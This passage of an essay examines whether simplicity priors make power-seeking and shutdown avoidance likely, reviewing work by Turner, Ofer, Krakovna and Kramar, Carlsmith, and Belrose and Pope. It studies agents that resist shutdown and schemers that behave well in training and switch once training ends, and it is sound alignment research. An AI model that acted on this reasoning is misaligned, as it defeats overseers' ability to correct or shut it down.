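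The value of q depends on how easy the log is to read. Ofer argued that many realistic environments contain a log implicitly, because one can work out the complete history of actions from the present state. This is true of any deterministic environment whose rules also run backwards and where different actions always have different effects. Ofer suggested a security camera as an everyday example. Turner objected that a camera stops recording the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the imagined log continues. Ofer replied that we could imagine the agent still choosing actions inside a sealed box, where they affect almost nothing else.

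Under a prior based on program length, it matters whether a reward program can copy the agent's history from a log or has to reconstruct it. Ofer accepted that rewarding a particular sequence is easier when the history is easy to compute. If the record is scattered over the positions of many atoms, the program has to contain the laws of motion, run them backwards and identify which movements were the agent's actions. That might take an enormous amount of time, but the universal prior penalises only length. If the laws are short, most of the extra bits specify what counts as an action, and goals that depend on the history could still have a noticeable share of the probability.

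## What can be guaranteed without knowing which goals are simplest?

In the corridor, a one-bit change in program length could decide whether most of the probability went to goals that favour avoiding shutdown. A few conclusions hold despite any such change. One holds for every goal, and so under every prior. The others are proven lower bounds on the probability that a universal prior gives to a class of goals, and these bounds can be extremely low.

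### When one action keeps everything the other offers

If everything the agent could reach after action b is also reachable after action a, then a is at least as good as b for every goal because, as with Tarsney's sets of lotteries, extra options can't lower the value of the best one. For example, if b leads to candy and a leads to a choice between candy and chocolate, an agent that values only candy does equally well with either action, and an agent that values only chocolate does better with a. No goal makes b the better choice, so the result holds even under a prior that puts 99.99% on the goal of having candy.

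However, the agent that values only candy has no reason to prefer a either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, work out when this weak preference becomes a strict one. In their model, the world consists of separate regions, the agent spends resources to act in them, and its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. Extra resources only widen the choice of actions, so they are "never detrimental". Suppose the agent could collect resources in one region at no lasting cost and without disturbing its plans elsewhere:

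- If the agent doesn't care what happens in that region, at least one optimal strategy collects resources there.
- If those resources also make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, every optimal strategy does so.
- The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

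For example, suppose the best outcome elsewhere is worth 10 without the region's resources and 12 with them. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most 1, the agent takes the resources. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by 3, the theorem guarantees nothing.

The second and third results depend on whether a goal can use the resources, so the prior matters again. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate both results with a world made of bits. The agent can permanently burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip another bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting more than others. If one region doesn't count and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If the region does count, the agent leaves at most one 0 in it and sets the rest to 1 or burns them.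 But a goal that counts unburned bits, whether 0 or 1, should have a program about as short as the one that counts 1s, and an agent with that goal burns no bits.

### Delaying shutdown is different from avoiding it

When applied to shutdown, the guarantee covers each one-step delay but not avoiding shutdown altogether. An agent that can shut down now can usually also shut down one step later, and under average reward a single step of delay makes no difference. So no goal makes shutting down now strictly better than waiting one step. The same argument applies at every later step, but an agent whose goal is to be in the shutdown state gets no reward if it waits forever.

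The guarantee doesn't apply under discounted reward, because even the single delay reduces the return, as the extra step in Hall did for the robot.

Turner and Ofer disagreed over a similar case, a robot in a room with a vase. Turner said that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, since a robot that leaves it intact can still break it later. Ofer pointed out that if we swap "broken" and "intact" in the description of every state, each goal that favours an intact vase becomes one that favours a broken vase, so there are as many goals of one kind as of the other. Turner replied that the claim should be that most agents will not break the vase *immediately*. Under average reward, and if the robot can break the vase later without losing reward, this is true of every goal in the weak sense, but we learn nothing from it about whether the vase is intact in the end.

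No stronger guarantee of this kind is possible. According to a new derivation, if even one lottery available after b is unavailable after a, b is strictly better for some goal. Tarsney lets agents choose between strategies at random, so the lotteries available after a form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also available. A flat surface can separate a convex set from any point outside it, and the direction of that surface gives a utility function that values the missing lottery above everything available after a. Small enough changes in the utilities don't reverse a strict preference, so we can choose utilities that are fractions, and a universal prior gives every list of fractions a positive probability. For any two actions, either every lottery available after b is also available after a, or b is strictly better for some goals with positive probability.

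### Turner's bound for copied options

The power-seeking theorems in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and in the earlier paper apply even when one action's options contain only a relabelled copy of the other's, not the options themselves. For example, if an agent can either take candy now or wait for chocolate or a hug, chocolate counts as a copy of candy. But waiting gives up the candy, so an agent that values only candy strictly prefers not to wait.

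A count of relabelled goals doesn't tell a forecaster how probable power-seeking is. As Thorstad notes, someone with credences over reward functions also has a credence that any given action is optimal. In 2021, Turner published an online post with a lower bound on that credence for a forecaster who uses a universal prior. Let φ be a permutation of the states that turns every goal favouring the non-power-seeking action into one favouring the power-seeking action, such as the swap of candy and chocolate. Then

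P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^-(K(φ) + O(1)) × P(not power-seeking).

Here "power-seeking" means that the goal makes the power-seeking action strictly optimal, "not power-seeking" means that it makes the alternative strictly optimal, and K(φ) is the description length of φ. The proof is short:

1. Take any program for a goal that favours candy, and put a description of φ in front of it, with an instruction to apply φ to the output.
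2. The new program prints a goal that favours waiting. It is K(φ) bits longer, plus a constant for the instruction, so its weight is smaller by the factor in the formula.
3. Different programs stay different when we add the same beginning to each. Summing over all the programs for candy goals gives the bound, and the normalising constant cancels because it is the same on both sides.

In the least favourable row of the earlier table, the programs for candy, chocolate and the hug took 3, 5 and 6 bits. If describing and applying the swap takes 4 bits, the bound guarantees that waiting is at least 1/16 as likely to be optimal as taking the candy. The true ratio is 3/8, six times the guaranteed minimum.

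### The missing description of the environment

The first version of Turner's post claimed that the constant in the exponent was "reasonably small" and did not depend on the environment. Turner argued that a program could find φ without spelling it out, by going through the permutations of the states, checking each one against the theorem's conditions and using the first that passed. The code for this search has a fixed length, however large the environment is. Rohin Shah, who had commented on a draft, repeated the point in a summary for an AI alignment newsletter, saying that for any goal that doesn't lead to power-seeking, there is one that does and is only slightly more complex.

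Ofer objected that the program can't check a permutation without knowing the environment, so it has to contain a description of the environment, and that description can be arbitrarily long. Turner accepted this and corrected the post, explaining that if the length of the input didn't count, any string would have a tiny description, because a program that copies its input could print the string when given the string. The corrected bound weakens as environments become more complex.

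The original claim is nearly right for the other version of the prior, which gives every reward program the environment as input. The search then needs only its fixed instructions and a few bits to identify the state and the two actions. So the mistake came from confusing K(R) with K(R given the environment).

The search also relies on the universal prior ignoring running time. An environment with 20 states has about 2.4 × 10^18 permutations. If a prior also added one bit of complexity for every doubling of running time, trying them all would add about 61 bits, or about 8,500 with a thousand states. Some other short edits, such as putting a minus sign in front of the reward, add almost no running time. Armstrong and Mindermann explore how their result about negated rewards extends to complexity measures that include computation time.

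### Can many permuted goals make up for the cost?

Shah tried to strengthen the argument by using many permutations instead of one. If a goal that doesn't lead to power-seeking has N permuted versions that do, and each is only slightly more complex, their combined probability might exceed that of the original.

Ofer replied that specifying one of N permutations takes about log₂ N bits. Each permuted goal therefore has about 1/N of the weight it would have without that cost, and adding up N of them gives

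N × 2^-(c + log₂ N) = 2^-c,

where c is the length of the instructions that all of them share. The gain and the cost cancel exactly, as they did when we lengthened the corridor.

Shah agreed about the extra bits needed for indexing but thought power-seeking would still be at worst a little less probable than its alternative, and that the bound was probably far from tight. Ofer answered that the real problem was c, because even for a very simple environment, the program would need far more than 100 bits to represent the environment and check the permutations. Shah retracted the original claim. Turner, who joined the exchange, still thought that a simplicity prior would change the numbers but not the overall conclusion, at least for utility functions over whole histories, where short programs can reward almost any sequence of actions.

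At 100 bits, the factor in Turner's bound is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. Even if the alternative were optimal with probability one half, the bound would guarantee only a 4 × 10^-31 probability of power-seeking.

A new derivation recovers part of Shah's idea without describing the map. Suppose the agent maximises average reward and can reach every state and stay there, as in the corridor. Shutdown is then strictly best only if the shutdown state has the highest reward. Any program for such a goal can be extended with instructions that find the highest-reward state and swap its reward with that of state j, where the number j is added at the end of the program. Whenever j isn't the shutdown state, the new goal favours avoiding shutdown. The added instructions don't use the map or the shutdown state, so their length of c bits is the same for every environment of this kind. Naming j among S states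 takes about log₂ S more bits, but S − 1 choices of j work, so the goals that favour avoiding shutdown have at least 2^-(c+1) times the total weight of those that favour shutdown. If c is ten, avoiding shutdown is at least 1/2,048 as likely to be strictly optimal as shutting down.

Going in the other direction is harder, because only one value of j turns a goal that avoids shutdown into one that favours it. The program has to name the shutdown state, which adds little to its length if that state is number 0 but much more if it is an ordinary state among billions. When we renumbered the corridor, shutdown likewise became very unlikely once it had an ordinary number. But the factor of 1/2,048 is only a lower limit, and shutdown could still be the more likely optimum in a language that describes it briefly.

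### Is the bound loose?

Turner never thought that the bound was close to the true value, and gave several reasons:

- The proof counts only those power-seeking goals that we get by permuting goals of the other kind. Many others have short programs of their own.
- It uses only one permutation. An environment with S states has S! permutations, at least half of which turn a given goal that doesn't seek power into one that at least weakly does, and it seems implausible that all of these have long descriptions.
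- It assumes nothing about how many more options the power-seeking action offers.

I find the first reason the most convincing. In the corridor, "maximise s" was itself short, and nobody would try to derive it by permuting "at 0". The second reason helps less than the size of S! suggests. The programs that describe permutations are prefix-free, so by Kraft's inequality the weights 2^-K(φ) add up to at most 1 over all permutations. Even with every permutation, this method of proof could show at best that power-seeking is about as likely as its alternative. To show that it is more likely, we need goals that the first reason covers.

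Turner added that a tight bound would be troubling too. If power-seeking had only 10^-30 times the probability of its alternative, then a prior with the relevant states swapped would make power-seeking almost certain. Turner suggested that we can often think of such a swap as a way for designers to misspecify a reward. How worrying this is depends on whether designers make that mistake, and we can't determine that from the description length of φ alone.

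### The same floor for shutdown

Turner called the bound "reasonable formal evidence that the simplicity prior has malign incentives". But we can get the same kind of lower bound on the probability of power-seeking without using permutations, and the method works equally well for bounding the probability of not seeking power.

Suppose that reward programs receive the environment as input, and consider this program: go through all lists of fractional rewards in a fixed order, work out the optimal policies for each, and print the first list that makes action a strictly optimal. Each step is a finite calculation if the environment's transition probabilities and γ are fractions. The program stops as long as at least one reward function makes a strictly optimal. If its instructions take c bits, including the bits that name the action, then

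P(a is strictly optimal) ≥ 2^-c, up to a constant factor,

in every environment where such a reward function exists. This derivation is also new, although the technique is standard.

Nothing in the program refers to power. If we replace the name of the power-seeking action with that of its alternative, we get a lower bound on the alternative's probability too. The two programs differ only by the few bits needed to name each action. The same argument applies to entering shutdown and avoiding it. (Under average reward, we have to search for a goal that makes it best to end up in shutdown, because no goal strictly favours shutting down at once if the agent can also do so later.) If c is 100 bits, both actions have a probability of at least roughly 10^-30, but one could still be 10^29 times as likely as the other.

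If programs don't receive the environment as input, the search program has to contain it, which makes the program longer and lowers the floor. In practice, a direct description of a goal is often much shorter than the search program. For example, the goal "1 in state 0" requires only the number of states, not a map of the environment.

A commenter on Turner's post suggested that a more promising use for such bounds would be to compare power-seeking goals with the goals people would want an AI system to have. Suppose the simplest goal is 20 bits shorter than the simplest one that matches human wishes, and a permutation that makes it power-seeking adds 15 bits. Some power-seeking goal is then 5 bits shorter than any goal people would want. Turner replied that the simplest goal is probably a constant, and permuting a constant changes nothing. The comparison would have to start from the simplest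 goal that isn't constant.

With the search program, we don't need a starting goal. If the program takes 100 bits and a particular description of human wishes takes 1,000, the goal that the search prints is about 2^900 times as likely as that description. This gap doesn't depend on close comparisons between short programs. But a search for a goal that favours shutdown has the same advantage, so the comparison shows that complicated goals are unlikely under this prior, not that power-seeking goals would take their place.

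### Two precedents from computer science

Everitt and colleagues use a similar search to limit how well any computable method can find the highest value of an unknown function, drawn from a universal prior, by testing one input at a time. A program called FINDWORST can run the method on every possible function and output the one on which it does worst. FINDWORST and the method together describe that function, and their combined length doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because programs in this setting are given the sets of inputs and values, which don't count toward program length. The worst function's probability therefore stays above a fixed minimum, so the average number of tests the method needs must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

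If the method takes 100 bits to describe, the constant of proportionality is on the order of 2^-100. Everitt and colleagues say that a bound this small is mainly of theoretical importance. With a million inputs, the lower bound is about 8 × 10^-25 tests, although every method needs at least one. The bound exceeds one test only with more than 10^30 inputs.

Their bound does eventually matter, because the worst-case value keeps growing. They note that the theorem has no impact on measures whose worst value stays limited. The probability that an action is optimal is one of these, since it can't exceed 1. A lower bound of 10^-30 for power-seeking therefore stays at 10^-30 however large the environment becomes.

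Everitt and colleagues extend the result to methods that no computer could carry out by considering functions that are 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is equally likely to be at any of N inputs, any method needs (N + 1)/2 tests on average to find it. These functions have the same form as the "at k" goals in the corridor, and the universal prior likewise gives at least a fixed share of its weight to a uniform distribution over all N of them. That share is enough to prove the search result because the class as a whole is hard for every method, whereas in the power-seeking problem some members of the class favour one action and some the other, depending on the map.

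The technique goes back to an earlier theorem about running time. Li and Vitanyi (1992) show in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that this theorem holds for any algorithm that always halts. If inputs of a given length are weighted by a universal prior, the algorithm's average running time on them is within a constant factor of its longest.

Li and Vitanyi's proof builds a second distribution, which moves all the weight at each input length onto the first input that takes the longest. An algorithm can approximate this distribution from below, so the universal prior is at least as large up to a constant factor. The slowest input therefore holds at least a fixed share of the weight at its length. That factor can be exponential in the length of the program that describes the second distribution, and Li and Vitanyi stress that the average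 is closest to the worst case when the slow inputs are easy to describe.

The main example is Quicksort, a common sorting method. On a randomly ordered list of a thousand items, a basic version that always compares the other items with the first one makes about 11,000 comparisons on average. On a list that is already sorted, it makes about 500,000. Sorted lists are among the simplest lists, so a universal prior might give them a substantial share of the probability. If that share were 10%, the average would be at least 50,000 comparisons. If we knew only that the share was at least 2^-100, the theorem would still hold but would give no useful bound for a list of this size.

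For Quicksort, we can point to the simple inputs that make it slow. The equivalent for power-seeking is an explicit short reward program that strictly favours one action in a given environment. Each such program adds its full probability to the lower bound for the action it favours. In the original corridor language, "maximise s" alone gives avoiding shutdown a probability of at least 15%, and "at 0" alone gives shutdown at least 7.6%.

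## What changes when the goal must also fit training?

The weights so far describe an agent about which we know nothing. Training adds evidence, because some goals would not have produced the behaviour that the developers ended up with. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the prior:

P(R | behaviour) = P(R) × P(behaviour | R) / P(behaviour).

Here P(R) is the prior probability of a reward function R, and P(behaviour | R) is the chance that an agent with that goal would behave as the trained agent does. P(behaviour) is the average of that chance over all goals, so it is the same for every R. So if two goals are equally likely to produce the trained behaviour, their relative odds after training are the same as under the prior.

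### The corridor after training

Suppose we train an agent in the eight-state corridor from earlier, and it walks from state 1 to state 7, then stays there for ten steps. We also assume an agent walks straight to its favourite state if it has one, and otherwise picks at random among equally good moves.

| Goal | Prior weight | Chance of this behaviour | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise s | 64 | 1 | 97% |
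| At 7 | 2 | 1 | 3% |
| Constant | 256 | 1 in 746,496 | 0.0005% |
| Not at 0 | 16 | 1 in 497,664 | 0.00005% |
| Minimise s, at 0, at 1 to 6 | 76 | 0 | 0 |

The constant had 61% of the probability before training and has almost none afterwards, because an indifferent agent could have walked to state 7 and stayed there but would very rarely have done so by chance. The "not at k" goals also end up with almost none. If we had required only that the behaviour be optimal, the constant would have had 74% of the remaining probability.

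"Maximise s" takes 3 bits and "at 7" takes 8, so the odds are 2^5, or 32, to 1 in favour of "Maximise s", both before and after training. More training in the same corridor can't change these odds, because the same moves are best under both goals. For the same reason, it can't make priors built on different machines converge.

The two goals lead to different behaviour in a corridor with 16 states. An agent that maximises s walks on to state 15, while one that wants to be at 7 stops there. The prior therefore gives testable odds of 32 to 1 that the agent will walk on. If position stands for the resources an agent controls, training an agent to acquire a moderate amount would most likely produce one that wants as much as it can get. The odds would be even in a language with a three-bit name for "at 7".

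A few tests in the longer corridor would distinguish the two goals. Suppose an agent makes the move its goal recommends 90% of the time and the other goal's move 10% of the time, independently at each test. Each test then changes the odds by a factor of nine, or about 3.2 bits. Two tests in which the agent stops at 7 would outweigh a 5-bit advantage, and 32 would outweigh a 100-bit one. Description length therefore matters much more between goals that training never separates than between goals that it does.

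### Goals that agree on the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent's action was the best one in each state it visited. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random, with equal probability for each.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training rewards. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

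The theorem is about an agent in a situation unlike any in training, where one action shuts it down. The proof builds on a result by Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which answers the earlier question of whether more swaps make a count more lopsided. If each goal that favours one action has n different permuted versions that favour the other, at least n times as many goals in every orbit favour the other action. Krakovna and Kramar apply this in four steps:

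1. Suppose that shutting down is best under some goal. The agent visits the shutdown state once, but it can return to some other state X again and again. If the agent is patient enough, these visits count for more than one visit even after discounting, so the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for X.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly at X, so shutting down is no longer best.
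3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one did.
4. If there are n states like X, there are n such swaps. At least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown.

With 99 such states, the share is at least 99%. The third step works if the agent could not have reached the unseen states during training. Otherwise, the rewards of those states might have changed which action was best in training.

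The objection that an agent acts on its own values, not on permuted ones, is weaker here than it was against the original theorems, because the agent's training behaviour can't rule out the permuted goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* includes this result among the theorems it criticises, though. The theorem still depends on weighting the permuted goals equally, but a universal prior gives most of the probability that remains after training to programs that extend a simple rule to the unseen states.

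The conclusion may still hold under a universal prior, for a different reason. According to a new argument from the proof's first step, a very patient agent prefers shutdown only if its goal gives some reward to shutdown and almost none to any state the agent could keep returning to. A program that fits the training data and leads the agent to prefer shutdown would have to single out a shutdown state the agent has never seen, which takes extra bits.

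However, this depends on the assumption that rewards are never negative. Developers often subtract a point per step so that an agent finishes quickly. If an agent has learned that goal and cannot finish from where it is, it loses a point with each further step, so its best option is to shut down. Adding a constant to make every reward positive would change the agent's preference, because it would collect the constant more times in a long run than in a short one. Krakovna and Kramar would like others to relax the assumption about rewards, along with the random choice of goal and the complete separation between training and the new situation.

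### When every goal fits the training data

Complicated training might seem to eliminate the shortest goals. Given the environment, a planning program can compute the optimal policy from the reward function, so describing the policy takes at most as many bits as the reward function and the planner combined. If the trained behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe and the planner takes 100, any goal that makes this behaviour uniquely optimal takes at least 900 bits, which would rule out a three-bit goal.

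The exception is an agent whose environment includes the training process. If it knows that its developers will modify or discard it for behaving badly, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goal is. The 1,000 bits can then come from the agent's knowledge of what the developers reward, and the goal can be as short as we like. AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls this scheming, and his report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines how likely it is.

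To add this possibility to the corridor, suppose the agent cares only about where it is after training, and knows that it will be free to move then if it goes to state 7 now. Every goal that isn't indifferent leads to the same behaviour in training, so training eliminates none of them. "At 7" has 1.3% of their weight and "maximise s" has 41%. Goals that favour shutdown, which ordinary training eliminated completely, also have 41%.

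According to one counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because very many long-term goals would motivate scheming and few other goals earn high reward. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* considers a different argument, which needs only one of these long-term goals. If training favours simple goals, it can select the simplest goal that motivates scheming, whereas an agent that honestly pursues its task needs a goal that matches the task.

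Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of how much this could save. The first is based on how many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the total. But a schemer has to understand honesty too, if only to imitate it, so any saving has to come from the step that turns a concept the model already has into a goal.

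The second estimate concerns this smaller number of parameters. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own code, so the average code in an efficient system is at most 50 bits long. If the intended goal has a code of average length and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer's goal needs at most 50 fewer parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the difference may be very small, since 50 parameters are one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

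Under a universal prior, though, a 50-bit advantage multiplies the odds by 2^50, or about 10^15. The estimate is reassuring if parameters are a budget in which 50 more or fewer hardly matter, and alarming if each additional bit halves a goal's probability. Carlsmith mentions the second view, which he attributes to AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, but does not adopt it.

Even on that view, a well-known goal keeps a guaranteed share of the probability. According to a new derivation from Kraft's inequality, a goal with a code of b bits has a probability of at least 2^-b, however many other goals would motivate scheming. This minimum is 12.5% if training makes the intended goal so prominent that its code takes only three bits, but it is negligible if the code takes 50 bits.

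The simplicity argument also implies, oddly, that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, strong selection for simplicity should produce agents that want hydrogen even if they were trained to collect gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this and expects goals to be related to training. One could reply that whatever matters in training becomes simple for the model to pursue, but then the intended goal becomes simpler too. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, an agent can't protect its current goal by behaving well, so it loses one of the main reasons to scheme.

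Comparing only goals also leaves out the reasoning a schemer needs to decide when to behave well and when to stop, which may itself take parameters. *Scheming AIs* compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. One enjoys the work, and the other loves animals and wants the wages so they can donate them to animal charities. The second would probably do the job worse, because compassion would get in the way. If an AI system's values and abilities are mixed together in this way, a schemer may not perform as well in training as a system that likes its task. Overall, Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be quite small.

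### Does the failure to overfit refute counting?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the counting argument with a parody. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so the same reasoning implies that trained networks should nearly always overfit.

In one example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training pairs. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer for all 992 training pairs. The fraction of these that are also right on at least half of the other pairs is too small for standard software to compute, yet networks trained on this problem generalise.

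Networks can overfit when trained to do so. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training from the same starting point reached 98.5%, so it avoids bad solutions that exist close to the good ones.

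Belrose and Pope conclude that counting relies on an unsound principle, the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours one over another. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parody refutes an equal count of functions, but a universal prior doesn't count functions equally. Hubinger replied that we should count programs instead. A straight line through some data points has a short program, and we can pad that program with useless instructions in a huge number of ways. On a tape of 20 random bits, a 3-bit program leaves room for 2^17 endings and an 8-bit program for 2^12. The shorter program starts 32 times as many tapes, which is the same ratio as between "maximise s" and "at 7". A commenter on the essay called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", and this is right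 for tapes. But a goal can have a high count of tapes even if almost no other goal resembles it, so the count doesn't support the claim that a property shared by most goals is likely.

Turner objected that Hubinger's arguments can't have been based on counting settings of a network's parameters, since Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count them. If the arguments concern a universal prior instead, Turner considers them irrelevant to neural networks.

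Belrose and Pope's second parody is that a preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting, because a network that overfits could use a very simple function outside the training set, such as always answering zero. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to something else doesn't seem simple. Program length supports his reply, because a program that adds correctly on the 992 training pairs and answers zero everywhere else has to specify those pairs. If someone picked them at random, listing them takes about 18,000 bits, according to a new calculation, while a program for ordinary addition is far shorter.

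But some switches add little to a program's length. "Add correctly, except when the first number is 7,777" takes perhaps a few dozen extra bits, and it fits the training data if that number never came up. Scheming would also be a short switch if the agent could use a short test to detect that training is over. The success of addition networks is good evidence against patternless behaviour on new inputs, but much weaker evidence against a simple rule with a rare exception.

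Carlsmith also questioned whether the failure of one counting argument discredits all others. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If Bob ate out on Saturday, he probably ate at a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he recently went golfing, although the town has many more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much, but learning about his taste in food should. Carlsmith agrees that, for AI systems, good evidence about which goals training favours would similarly soon outweigh any count.

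Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. Another commenter pointed out that in CoinRun, placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin. That fits the arithmetic for the longer corridor, where a few informative tests outweighed the prior. Moving the coin would not work on a schemer, which would fetch it in those episodes too.

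*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), the newest contribution to this dispute, compares it to a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick two random points on the edge and join them, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no meaning until we choose a procedure, and the post argues that the same is true of random goals.

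In the comments, a reader proposed a procedure similar to a universal prior: draw an agent's goal from all valid programs, weighted by their length. The reader would have bet 999,999 to 1 against any particular elaborate goal. The post's author thought this a reasonable prior but not a privileged one, since there are many ways to encode a goal. As an example from biology, the author noted that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A universal prior resolves the puzzle about the circle by fixing a procedure, but it leaves the choice of machine open, and nobody has shown that training draws goals in this way.

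### Behaviour without a goal

The posterior for the corridor assumed that the agent acts optimally for some goal. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the first half of that assumption and ask which pairs of a planner and a reward function are simplest, given a person's behaviour. They find that these three are close to the minimum:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour
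- a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- the same reward and planner, both negated

Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. All three pairs come close to this limit because they need only a few instructions beyond a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, since they give no information about what the person wants.

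They argue that a sensible account of someone's values and biases takes more bits. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to include its strength for each. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so an account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that a contrived language could make the sensible account the shortest.

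For the trained agent in the corridor, the first degenerate pair might be the rule "always move right". This rule produces the same behaviour as "maximise s", including walking on to state 15 in the longer corridor. To tell the two apart, we could number a new corridor from right to left. An agent that maximises s would then go left, while one that follows the rule would still go right. The same two explanations could account for the CoinRun agent's run to the end of the level.

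The difference matters for power-seeking because an agent whose goal is to reach high-numbered states will fetch a key if a locked door is in the way, while an agent that has only learned to move right will walk into the door. Belrose and Pope think real systems are closer to the second kind. In their view, these systems learn many habits suited to particular situations, and people call the pattern a "goal".

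Describing a system by its habits takes more bits as its tasks become more varied. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually much more compact than the policy, especially for tasks that require planning. Separate rules for a thousand mazes may take thousands of bits, while one planner and the goal "reach the exit" cover them all. Goal-directed explanations are therefore shorter for systems that succeed at many different tasks, but not for a system that we have watched in a single corridor.

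### Do trained networks resemble a universal prior?

A neural network's parameters determine which function it computes. Many parameter settings give the same function, just as many programs print the same output. Setting the parameters at random gives a prior over functions that resembles the universal prior in form.

According to *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024), Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested untrained networks in this way on Boolean functions, which turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The networks favoured simple functions, even though there are 2^128 such functions with seven inputs and picking one uniformly at random would almost never give a simple one.

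*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that this bias is strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. In the universal prior, the lower weight of longer programs similarly offsets their greater number. But the paper finds that the network's prior depends on how the network is set up, and that the bias weakens when the random parameters vary more widely. The set-up therefore affects the network's prior much as the reference machine affects the universal prior.

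A prior at random parameters would matter little if it didn't affect which functions training finds. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares the functions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, with those that Bayes' rule would favour. SGD adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce errors. The paper concludes that SGD is "almost" a Bayesian sampler, which supports using a posterior like the one for the corridor. It adds that simplicity improves results on new examples when the data have a simple pattern, but is likely to hurt them when the data are closer to random.

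The argument behind Dingle and colleagues' bound offers a theoretical explanation for the bias, but Carlsmith suspects that the explanation is almost empty. The argument applies to any distribution, so it can't show that networks prefer functions we would independently call simple. Measurements that use a separate standard of simplicity, such as how well a function's outputs compress, are better evidence.

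They still leave a wide gap between networks and a universal prior over goals. Networks have limited parameters and do limited computation per answer, so none could carry out in a single pass the long searches that some of the proven lower bounds on power-seeking rely on. Belrose, who has worked on what "simple" means for networks, would be "shocked" if that kind of simplicity had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

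Another problem is that the measurements concern functions from inputs to outputs, which for an agent means policies rather than goals. A bias towards simple policies would favour "always move right" over a planner with a goal, at least until the tasks are varied enough for the planner to be the shorter description. Carlsmith also points out that if networks favour simple functions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, this explanation doesn't extend to goals. The world contains no true goal that a simple guess would be more likely to match.

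### What reward does in training

Turner now thinks the original power-seeking paper misdescribes the role of reward. Its theorems are about agents that act optimally for a reward function, which encourages readers to assume that a system trained on a reward will try to maximise it.

In common training methods, the reward does something more limited. After the agent acts, the method changes the network's parameters so as to make that action more or less likely in similar situations. In the simplest version,

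change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely.

A reward of 2 makes the change twice as large as a reward of 1. The formula doesn't require the network to represent the reward or have it as a goal. Turner and Tadepalli already said in a footnote that reward modifies how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that it pursues reward in new situations.

Turner's later comments are harsher. In 2024, Turner regretted having spent thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of this confusion. Turner also no longer endorses the post that contained the bound for simplicity priors. According to a note on the post, its technical explanations are correct but its speculation seems wrong.

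This criticism separates two priors that are easy to confuse, though it doesn't affect the mathematics. One is over the reward functions developers write, which are often short because people have to write them. The other is over the goals networks learn, which may not be short even when the reward function is. Krakovna and Kramar avoid the confusion by treating the learned goal as separate from the training reward, though they still assume that the network learns a goal. Turner thinks the best argument for reward-seeking comes from the human brain, which learns partly from reward and often comes to care about something close to it.

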